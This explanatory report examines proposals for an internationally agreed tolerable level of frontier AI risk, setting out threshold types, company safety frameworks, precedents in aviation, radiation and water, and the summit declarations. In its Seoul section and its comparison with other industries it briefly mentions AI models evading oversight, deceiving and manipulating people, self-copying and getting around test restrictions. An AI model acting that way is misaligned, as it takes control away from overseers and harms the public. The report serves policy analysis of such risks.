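# Proposals for an Internationally Agreed Tolerable Level of Frontier AI Risk

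## What a tolerable level of risk is and why states might set one together

A tolerable level of risk is the most risk that those setting the limit will allow from an activity, given its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Regulators set such levels for nuclear power stations, aircraft and ships. Some governments, researchers and campaigners propose that states agree on one for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that developers build on them. As of early December 2026, no body of states has agreed on one. Each company that builds these systems decides for itself how much risk to accept, and companies seldom state that limit as a number.

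The set of models called "frontier" changes as new ones are released. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) listed GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and newer models are now far more capable than all three. An agreement on frontier AI would soon apply to systems that did not exist when states signed it.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, the collapse of vital systems or a lasting loss of human control, up to human extinction. The routes researchers discuss most are cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists with biological weapons and AI systems that evade human control. Companies often set the threshold for catastrophic harm much lower. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, covers the risk that a model materially contributes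 to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risk

Safety engineers define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. People consider benefits only afterwards, when they decide how much risk to allow, so two people can agree on a risk estimate and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

British nuclear regulation shows how that decision works. By the figures that Koessler and colleagues cite, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". A plant whose risk falls between the two may run, but the operator must keep reducing the risk until any further measure would cost grossly more than it would gain. This rule is called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". People tolerate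 a risk in this range for the sake of a benefit, but they still want it reduced. The tolerable level is the upper limit of the range, here one in 10,000.

A limit normally applies to residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards and tests. Some AI developers instead look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline such as the world without that model. They disagree about which baseline to use.

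### Four forms of limit

A risk threshold is a level of likelihood and severity of harm above which an activity must stop or change. For example, a new model might be allowed to raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing more than $10 billion in damage by at most one percentage point.

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, and developers use it as a stand-in for risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards. The threshold does not measure how likely anyone is to misuse that ability or how much damage would follow.

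A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

A red line prohibits a use, behavior or capability regardless of its benefits. An example would be a rule that no AI system may ever hold the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such a rule can be applied without first estimating a probability. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett et al., 2025) quotes guidance from the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies that is similar in form, describing certain kinds of AI development as "not acceptable".

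Among the three measurable forms of threshold, those more relevant to harm are harder to measure. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but the count is of little use for judging danger. Tests can show what a model does, though harm also depends on who has access to it and how well society has prepared. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore suggest using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Without that step, a company may unknowingly accept quite different levels of risk in its capability thresholds for biology and hacking. The labels can also mislead, as in 2023, when OpenAI used the name "risk thresholds" for limits that it defined by capability.

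### Reading a probability

A risk ceiling is a tolerable level stated as a maximum probability of a defined harm over a defined period. Take a ceiling of one in a million per year on human extinction. About 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is:

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 per year

A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year worldwide. That figure is an average over many imagined years. Everyone dies in one in a million of them, and nobody dies in nearly all the rest. Even so, a ceiling at this level means that each person's yearly chance of death is only one in a million, the point at which British nuclear regulators begin to call a risk broadly acceptable.

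Regulators in several fields handle this by setting separate limits for large accidents. They chart the number of deaths against the yearly frequency of accidents at least that deadly, and draw the limit as a line, so that deadlier accidents have to be rarer. Even such a chart doesn't show how extinction differs from a long series of smaller disasters, which could kill as many people in total but would leave survivors to recover and later generations to follow.

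Yearly figures also add up over time. If the probability of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a yearly risk of 1% over ten years:

1 − 0.99^10 = 1 − 0.904 = 0.096, or about 9.6%

Over a century, the same 1% yearly risk accumulates to 63%. The formula assumes that the risk is the same each year and independent of other years, which may well be wrong for AI. If the main danger lies in the first systems able to escape human control, most of the risk falls in a few years, and a constant yearly ceiling would fit it badly.

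A limit on risk has to specify the harm and the period as well as the probability. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 means 0.005 expected deaths per year if the event would kill 50 people, and 800,000 if it would kill everyone. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour and nuclear regulators per plant-year, but AI has no equally natural unit, since many copies of one model can run at once.

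And it has to say what it covers. Suppose that states tolerate a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, that twelve developers are active with five models each in service, and that everyone uses the full allowance. The risk to the world then depends on what the one in 10,000 applies to:

| The limit applies to | Risk to the world in one year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 0.01% | 0.1% |
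| Each developer | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| Each model | 0.6% | 5.8% |

The same words in a treaty could permit nearly sixty times as much risk under one reading as under another. The table treats the risks as independent. The totals would be lower if every model had the same flaw, because the risks would overlap, and could be higher if models interacted badly. There is no settled way to add up these risks for AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers tend to judge each risk separately and often leave out, or leave implicit, how the risks combine. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

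### Who sets the level now

Developers set the tolerable level of risk through safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they test for and what they do when a threshold is reached. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, eleven other companies have since followed, many of them after a pledge at the 2024 Seoul summit.

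Most of these policies set capability thresholds. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit evaluator METR found them in nine policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The thresholds imply that a model is safe enough if it stays below them, or crosses them with the right safeguards. Companies rarely say how safe that is. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some harms and promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it gives no number for "acceptable". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) grades dangers in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". Those words may reflect careful judgment, but an outsider cannot tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a million, and on the arithmetic above the difference is enormous.

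Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores measure written policies, so a company could be more or less careful in practice than its policy suggests.

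Where numbers do appear, they can measure something other than the chance of harm. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI has committed that its models will answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Turning this limit on test answers into a chance of mass death would take a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to harm, with a likelihood attached to each step.

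Companies usually make the final decision internally as well. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The company can also rewrite the rules, and in August 2026 it was reported to be doing so after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Companies can use the same freedom to be stricter. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic itself could decide whether to pause and when to resume.

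Governments have begun to attach legal force to these policies without setting the level themselves. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company can also limit its exposure to fines by promising less in its framework. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice have somewhat less freedom, because their frameworks must meet criteria for what they contain. In aviation, by contrast, the regulator decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds for AI too, because most of the people who would be harmed are outside the companies.

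### The case for a joint level

A national regulator could take over that decision without any treaty. The argument for an international limit is that an engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond human control would not stay in the country that produced it. Suppose one state holds its developers to a yearly extinction risk of one in a million and another tolerates one in 1,000. The citizens of both then live with a risk of about one in 1,000, and the strict state could relax its limit tenfold and barely change anyone's risk. The strict state's developers may also fall behind. Companies already face a version of this problem. Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, citing a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several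 developers and one company's restraint cannot keep it low. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the pressure on both companies and countries not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together, but leaves open how much risk would justify using them.

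## Numeric risk levels that states already share: aviation, radiation and drinking water

Aviation, radiation protection and drinking water are well-documented examples of fields in which states have agreed on numeric risk levels. The figures come from accident counts, studies of exposed people and animals, and in some cases simply convention. The bodies that set the levels have different powers, and states can depart from some levels more easily than from others.

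### Aviation: catastrophic failures

Two aviation risk limits are easy to confuse because both amount to a few in a billion per flight hour. National and regional regulators set the limit on how often an aircraft's own systems may fail catastrophically. States jointly set the limit on how often aircraft may collide in mid-air, through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

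The first figure is a design standard. In the United States, as Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The derivation starts from the accident record. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of these. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allows one such accident per ten million hours from all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the remaining step. A large aircraft is assumed to have 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each gets a hundredth of the allowance:

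0.000001 × 10% ÷ 100 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion per hour

The 100 is a round assumption and not a count of anything.

Nobody can check the probability of a catastrophic failure by waiting for accidents, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours. The manufacturer therefore calculates the probability before the aircraft enters service, from the failure rates of components and the ways failures can combine, and the regulator reviews the calculation. The regulator also rejects any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however rare that failure is.

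Some equipment falls outside the probability requirement. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, emergency evacuations, for example, have too many possible causes for anyone to determine their probability. The agency instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for escape equipment.

No treaty contains the one-in-a-billion figure. The US regulation requires that catastrophic failures be "extremely improbable", and guidance supplies the number. The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply. The European Union has a parallel standard, and the two sides have worked since 1992 to align their rules. Where the rules differ, a manufacturer seeking approval in both places must satisfy both, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the latest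 revision of the US regulation. Almost every organization that commented on the draft asked the FAA to move closer to the European text.

Even so, regulators were slow to align their criteria. The main criteria date from 1970, and under them regulators could still certify an aircraft with a hidden failure that could be catastrophic if one more failure occurred. An expert working group recommended common criteria in 2010, which the European Union adopted in 2020 and the United States in 2024.

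### Aviation: collisions

ICAO's figure came from a decision about whether to let aircraft fly closer together to save fuel and ease crowding. In 1960 the minimum vertical gap between aircraft flying above 29,000 feet doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 feet, because pressure altimeters lose accuracy with height. After the fuel shortages of the 1970s, states wanted to return to the smaller gap but had no agreed way to judge whether it was safe. Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and four western European countries studied the question during the 1980s, according to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012).

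To judge the smaller gap, states needed a "target level of safety", which this report calls a tolerable level of risk. The usual method was to project the worldwide accident record forward to about 2000, assuming some improvement, and give collisions a share of the total. Another was to work out how many years would pass between collisions and adjust the target until that interval seemed acceptable. The national targets ranged from one fatal accident per 100 million flight hours to one per billion. States agreed to use 2.5 per billion flight hours for collisions that result from aircraft failing to hold their height accurately.

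That left out human error. In 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to introduce the smaller gap. Its planning group added an overall target of 5 in a billion per flight hour for a loss of vertical separation from any cause, including mistakes by pilots and controllers. ICAO describes this as the objective applied worldwide, although its manual says each region should set the overall figure by agreement.

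Two aircraft collide only if they overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment. Analysts therefore multiply how often aircraft pass one another by the chance that they overlap in the other two directions. ICAO's planning values assume that an aircraft meets 2.5 others per hour coming the opposite way on the same route at the next flight level, that such a pair overlaps sideways with a probability of 0.058, and that the vertical gap has vanished with a probability of 1.7 in 100 million:

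2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 = 0.0000000025, or 2.5 in a billion per hour

The traffic figures for a real region come from flight records, which states in Asia and the Pacific collect every December. Ground stations and satellite-based units measure how well aircraft hold their height. They can detect a faulty altimeter, which neither the pilot nor the controller would notice.

Analysts estimate the risk from human error using reports of aircraft flying at the wrong height. They count the minutes each aircraft spent there and the levels it crossed without permission, then use traffic density to convert these into a collision risk. For 2023, the Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM Risk Assessment in the Brisbane, Honiara, Melbourne, Nauru, and Port Moresby* (2024) counted 65 reports in 1.18 million flight hours and estimated a total risk of 1.51 in a billion. Almost half of the operational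 part of that risk came from one error, in which an aircraft entered Australian-controlled airspace 2,000 feet away from its notified level and stayed there for 13 minutes. The estimate can therefore change from year to year even if no aircraft collide.

Regional agencies repeat the calculation every year. These are results for 2025 from ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) and ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), which records a July meeting of the region's monitoring group:

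| Airspace | Flight hours in 2025 | Fatal accidents per billion flight hours (target: 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific, whole area | 3,840,508 | 5.67 |
| Asia, whole area | 11,115,453 | 1.55 |
| Australia and neighbors | 1,354,591 | 2.2 |
| Indonesia | 852,382 | 2.17 |
| China | 2,343,365 | 0.92 |
| North Korea | 319 | 0 |

Risk in the Pacific was above the target, at 5.67 in a billion. At that level, the region's traffic would produce a fatal accident about once in 46 years, compared with once in 52 years at the target. (ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, so the expected interval between collisions is twice as long.) Flights continued, and on the routes between North America and Hawaii, where the risk was highest, it fell from 15.1 in a billion in 2024 to 6.4 in 2025 after controllers changed how they worked. Under ICAO's manual, when a region exceeds the target, its planning group should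 find the cause and try to reduce the risk, but no one is required to close the airspace.

These risk estimates depend on the quality of the reports behind them. North Korea's estimate of zero is based on 319 flight hours and an email saying that no aircraft had strayed from its assigned height. At the July 2026 meeting, ICAO's monitoring group recommended keeping Afghanistan and Myanmar on a list of deficient states, which is itself the penalty, for failing to submit data. India stayed on the list because 48% of its required height checks were outstanding. National regulators also act on the monitoring results. Malaysia's regulator, CAAM, did so in July 2025 with *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025), which warned airlines and air traffic services about errors in handing aircraft from one control center to the next.

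Rules for individual aircraft are firmer. The state where an aircraft or its operator is registered must approve the aircraft before it may use the smaller gap, and other regions normally accept that approval. Where national rules allow, controllers can refuse clearance to an aircraft that does not comply.

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created ICAO, also allows states to depart from ICAO's formal standards. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so that other states can see it. The collision target appears in a manual and in regional agreements rather than in a formal standard, so a state can miss it without filing anything. States' freedom to depart from ICAO's rules is limited, however. The rules of the air apply over the high seas without national exceptions, and states need not recognize certificates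 that fall below ICAO's minimum standards, so an airline from a country with lax certification could lose access to foreign airspace.

### Radiation

The international limit on radiation exposure comes from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent group of scientists, founded in 1928, in which no government has a vote. The ICRP recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from planned activities such as running nuclear plants. A sievert measures radiation dose, weighted by the harm it does to the body. The limit excludes medical treatment and natural background radiation, which averages about 2.4 millisieverts a year worldwide.

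In 1977 the Commission compared radiation with the risks that people accept in everyday life and concluded that a yearly risk of death between one in a million and one in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to any member of the public. Its limit at the time was 5 millisieverts a year. It lowered the principal limit to 1 millisievert in 1985 and confirmed that figure in 1990, after new data had raised its estimate of the cancer risk. It also noted that natural background radiation, excluding radon, is about 1 millisievert a year and at least twice that in some places, a difference that few people consider when choosing where to live.

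The Commission's 2007 recommendations put the harm at 5.7% per sievert for the whole population, of which 5.5 percentage points are for cancer and 0.2 for inherited disease. For one year at the public limit:

0.001 sievert × 0.057 per sievert = 0.000057, or about one in 17,500

This is the lifetime harm that one year's exposure adds, since a cancer may appear decades later. The coefficient also adjusts for how deadly each cancer is and how early it occurs, so it is not just a probability of death. For fatal risk the Commission uses a rounder 5% per sievert, which gives a risk of one in 20,000. Someone who received the full limit every year for 70 years would add about 0.4% to their lifetime risk.

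The result is more than 50 times the level that British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable, one in a million a year, and about half the level they call unacceptable. The Commission treats 1 millisievert as an upper limit, not as a safe dose, and operators must still keep doses below it as low as reasonably achievable. People who live near nuclear plants usually receive far less.

Most of the evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers have followed since 1950. Many received doses far above 1 millisievert, all at once. To estimate the risk from lower doses, the Commission assumes that risk falls in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, and it halves the estimated risk per unit of dose to allow for the weaker effect of small or slow doses. No study could easily confirm this at 1 millisievert, because the few extra cancers would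 be hard to detect among the many that occur anyway. Some scientists think the assumption overstates the danger of small doses.

The limit reaches national law through the Basic Safety Standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body. Seven other international organizations co-sponsor the current edition, from 2014. The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and projects that it assists. Otherwise, countries decide for themselves whether to apply them. Behrens and Özcan, who compare four industries with AI in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, write that many IAEA standards leave the details of thresholds to national authorities.

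In practice most countries use the same public limit. The European Union made it binding in a 1996 directive and kept it in the 2013 replacement, which member states had to put into national law by February 2018. The United States adopted it in 1991 but kept a limit of 50 millisieverts a year for workers, although the Commission had just recommended an average of 20. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a binding treaty, leaves the number to each country by forbidding exposure above "prescribed national dose limits".

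A government can reconsider how a radiation limit was derived, as well as the limit itself. In May 2025, the US president ordered the country's nuclear regulator to reconsider its reliance on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose. The ordinary limit also does not apply in an emergency. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan evacuated areas where people might have received more than 20 millisieverts in a year, the lower end of the range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for emergencies.

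Workers wear dosimeters, which record their exposure, to show compliance. Members of the public don't wear them, so operators measure what a plant releases and model how it travels through air, water and food to the people most exposed. Regulators also take their own samples.

All of this concerns routine exposure, but countries set different numbers for reactor accidents. According to Behrens and Özcan, the United States accepts a risk of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. France sets its threshold at one in 100,000, while Britain relies more on case-by-case judgments under its ALARP rule.

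### Drinking water

The World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on drinking water give two benchmarks for tolerable risk. One covers chemicals that can cause cancer by damaging DNA. For these, the WHO normally sets the guideline at the concentration that would cause at most one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people who drink the water for 70 years. Toxicologists estimate that concentration by extrapolating from animal experiments or studies of exposed people, usually at much higher doses. The figure of one in 100,000 is an upper estimate, and the true risk may even be zero.

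For germs, a count of cancers is no use. WHO therefore measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and sets the tolerable burden at one in a million DALYs per person per year. The two benchmarks roughly match. If a cancer costs ten years of healthy life, a lifetime risk of one in 100,000, spread over 70 years, comes to:

0.00001 × 10 ÷ 70 = 0.0000014 DALYs per year

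The same burden allows mild illness to be far more common. A bout of mild diarrhea might cost a thousandth of a year of healthy life on average, counting the rare death. A person could then have a one-in-1,000 chance of it each year and remain within the benchmark:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001 DALYs per year

Engineers can't measure a millionth of a DALY in a glass of water, so they turn the benchmark into something they can test. They estimate how many germs the untreated water contains, how much water people drink and how likely a given number of germs is to make someone ill, then calculate how many germs the treatment has to remove. In a WHO example with ten *Cryptosporidium* parasites per liter of source water, treatment has to eliminate all but about one in a million. Waterworks then check that each step performs as planned and test the finished water for bacteria that indicate contamination.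 For chemicals, they measure the concentration directly.

Neither benchmark is binding. Trade law backs the international food standards, but a state that departs from WHO's water guidelines faces no penalty and doesn't have to tell anybody. WHO expects such departures and says that countries may choose a different cancer risk and multiply or divide the guideline value by ten. Where people catch the same diseases by many routes other than drinking water, it suggests that a burden of 1/100,000 or even 1/10,000 of a DALY may be a more realistic goal.

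National limits can be stricter or looser than WHO's guidelines. WHO's guideline for benzene is 10 micrograms per liter, which corresponds to its usual benchmark risk of one in 100,000. The United States allows 5 micrograms and the European Union 1, so the European limit implies a risk of about one in a million. When WHO lowered its arsenic guideline from 50 to 10 micrograms per liter in 1993, it estimated that even the new level carried a lifetime skin cancer risk of about six in 10,000, or 60 times the benchmark. It accepted this risk because lower concentrations were hard to measure and achieve. Bangladesh, where arsenic contaminates many wells, kept its limit at 50.

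### Whether the precedents apply to AI

In February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, the UK AI Security Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI companies, nonprofits and the EU's AI Office. The OECD's account of the discussion covers the comparison between AI and these industries under the heading "Beware the analogy". Participants' main reasons for caution were that frontier AI is new and keeps changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and that it is general-purpose, which makes it hard to say what harm it could do. Others objected that nuclear power was still new when people first discussed its thresholds.

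In 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed a numerical limit on how often reactors could release radioactive iodine, with larger releases having to be rarer. The industry had far less operating experience then than it has now, but Farmer could draw on failure rates for valves, pumps and pipes, and on the physics of how iodine spreads and its effects on the body. Those failure rates also didn't depend on anyone trying to cause a failure, whereas much of the risk from AI depends on people who look for ways around safeguards. A failure rate that testers measured last year may therefore be a poor guide to what an attacker will find next.

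Aviation analysts estimate collision risk mostly from near misses and measurements rather than past collisions, so a lack of past catastrophes is a smaller obstacle to estimating risk than it looks. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm from AI too. Aviation's near misses are so informative because analysts can use geometry to calculate the probability of a collision from the time an aircraft spent at the wrong height and the density of traffic. If a model helps someone with one step towards a biological weapon, or gets around a restriction during a test, there is no comparable formula for how close the event came to mass death. Counting such events would still reveal trends, but it would not by itself yield a probability of catastrophe.

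Radiation and water limits also depend on a known relation between dose and harm, which AI lacks. It is not clear what would count as a dose of AI. The computing power used in training can be measured precisely, but no one knows how it relates to deaths. Still, the radiation limit shows that states can reach agreement despite considerable scientific doubt. They agreed on 1 millisievert although no one could observe harm at that dose, because they accepted a common assumption about how harm rises with dose. An AI agreement could rest on similar conventions, if states accepted that experts might later find them wrong by a wide margin.

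The breadth of general-purpose AI is harder to deal with, because no one can list a model's routes to harm as confidently as engineers can list an aircraft's possible failures. Aviation's design figure divides an allowance among 100 imagined failures, and it would not hold if engineers had overlooked an important one. The hidden failures that US rules did not fully address until 2024 show that engineers can miss some even in a machine they designed part by part. The Paris participants also warned against applying the same standard in every domain, since loss of control over AI lacks the long record that cybercrime has.

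The most important difference between these limits and one for catastrophic risk is that regulators can learn from mistakes and correct these limits, because the harm comes in small, repeated amounts. When the estimated collision risk over the Pacific rose above the target, the monitoring agencies noticed, controllers changed their procedures and the estimate fell. If WHO sets a guideline too loosely, some people fall ill, researchers find out and the next edition is stricter. Regulators cannot test a limit on the risk of human extinction in this way, because the first clear evidence that it was too loose, or that a developer's estimate was wrong, could be the extinction itself.

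States also agree much less about large accidents than about risks to one person. Koessler and colleagues compared industries and found that many regulators use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. For a single accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000, and AI researchers worry about much larger catastrophes. The existing numbers therefore give negotiators a reasonable starting point for individual risk, but hardly any for the chance of one very large disaster.

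None of the derivations led to a single correct answer. The results of the studies behind the collision target differed by a factor of ten, and states picked a number in between. WHO chose its level of one in 100,000 and tells countries that they may choose a different one. Participants in Paris noted that exact probabilities can hide such value judgments, and they wanted the public to have a say in setting thresholds for AI. The lack of a single correct answer seems to count in favor of an AI agreement as much as against it, because states agreed on a collision target without one.

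An AI limit would probably be easier to manipulate than the limits for aviation and drinking water. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and that subjective methods make this easy. Aircraft manufacturers have a similar incentive when they calculate failure rates, but the regulator can check their component data, and aircraft in service provide more data. Agencies other than the airline can also measure an aircraft's height. Few such measurements bear directly on AI risk, so outsiders would have to examine the company's reasoning and its models from the inside.

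Aviation's treatment of evacuation equipment may be a closer precedent for AI than its one-in-a-billion figure. The FAA accepted that no one could calculate the probability for this equipment, and it required specific features and demonstrations instead. Capability thresholds for AI work in much the same way, because they trigger safeguards without an agreed estimate of how likely disaster is. States could agree on such requirements before they agree on a probability, but they would not know how much risk they had accepted.

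## Summit declarations from Seoul to the Manchester Compact

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out together when the risk from frontier AI becomes severe, the only such promise states have made. They hoped to have proposals ready for a summit in Paris nine months later, but no shared threshold followed. In November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a new agreement called the Manchester Compact, which so far has four principles but doesn't set a level of risk.

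### What ministers signed in Seoul

The Seoul summit followed one at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul, governments signed two main texts, which appear together in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration on May 21. The next day, a larger group of ministers signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, the only one of the two texts that contains a promise about thresholds.

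Ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such a risk, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. They did not commit to adopting any threshold. The British government, which co-hosted the summit with South Korea, described the plan more boldly in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds".

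The statement covers two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting around safeguards, by deceiving and manipulating people, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. Both descriptions concern what a model can do, and ministers did not specify how much assistance is meaningful or what probability and number of deaths would make a risk severe. They listed factors that an assessment might consider, such as a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how many people it reaches, but gave no method for combining them. Their list of severe risks omits weapons programs run by states and cyberattacks, the danger for which OpenAI's Astra reached the company's highest threshold two years later.

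Even if ministers had kept the promise, they would not necessarily have set a tolerable level of risk. The thresholds were to mark the point at which risk is severe *without* safeguards, whereas a tolerable level normally applies to the residual risk. Suppose that a model with no safeguards would have a 1% chance per year of helping someone start a deadly epidemic, and that safeguards stop 99% of these cases:

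0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000 per year

A Seoul-style threshold could establish that this model needs safeguards, but not whether the remaining risk of one in 10,000 is low enough.

China is the most important country that did not sign, although it sent officials, academics and company representatives to Seoul, who joined the ministers' discussion of AI safety. Russia did not sign either. The statement is a political declaration with no legal force, and it gave no institution the job of drafting the thresholds or checking on progress.

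### What companies promised in parallel

On the eve of the ministers' meeting, 16 companies accepted the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It was to explain how it had chosen the thresholds, give examples of them and monitor how close its models came to reaching them. It could continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguards could keep the risk below them, the company promised not to develop or deploy the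 model at all.

The companies thus accepted more than the states did. Their promise covered intolerable risk that remained after safeguards, and it attached a consequence to crossing the threshold. But each company set its own threshold, which it could base on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model or other factors, so long as someone could assess whether the model had crossed it.

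The companies promised to align their thresholds with relevant international agreements to which their home governments belong. If the ministers had made such an agreement on a threshold for biological weapons, for example, 15 of the 16 companies would have had to build it into their frameworks to keep their promise, even without a new law. The exception was Zhipu.ai, because China had not signed the ministers' statement. The ministers did not agree on any thresholds, so the companies had no common threshold to follow.

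Their frameworks have diverged accordingly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares how companies that accepted the commitments, some of them after the summit, define dangerous hacking ability. Amazon's threshold is a model that could help a moderately skilled attacker, with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge, find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them. One condition set by Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find unknown flaws or break critical infrastructure. Meta defines its threshold by outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. When the paper appeared in January 2026, xAI, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had not specified a threshold for cyberattacks. xAI relied on a basic policy of refusing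 harmful requests, while the other three acknowledged the danger. The same model could therefore exceed one company's threshold but not another's, and it would be hard to prove either company wrong.

### Paris and New Delhi

States carried out other parts of the Seoul program. Government testing bodies formed an international network in November 2024, and the scientific report on AI risks that ministers had asked for appeared in January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. Researchers and civil society groups sent the summit proposals for thresholds, but the governments there did not adopt any.

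The texts that followed show how the subject disappeared:

| Text | Who signed | What it contains on thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, with proposals hoped for by Paris |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | No threshold and no new date; a mention of the voluntary commitments made at earlier summits |
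| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No threshold; voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI |

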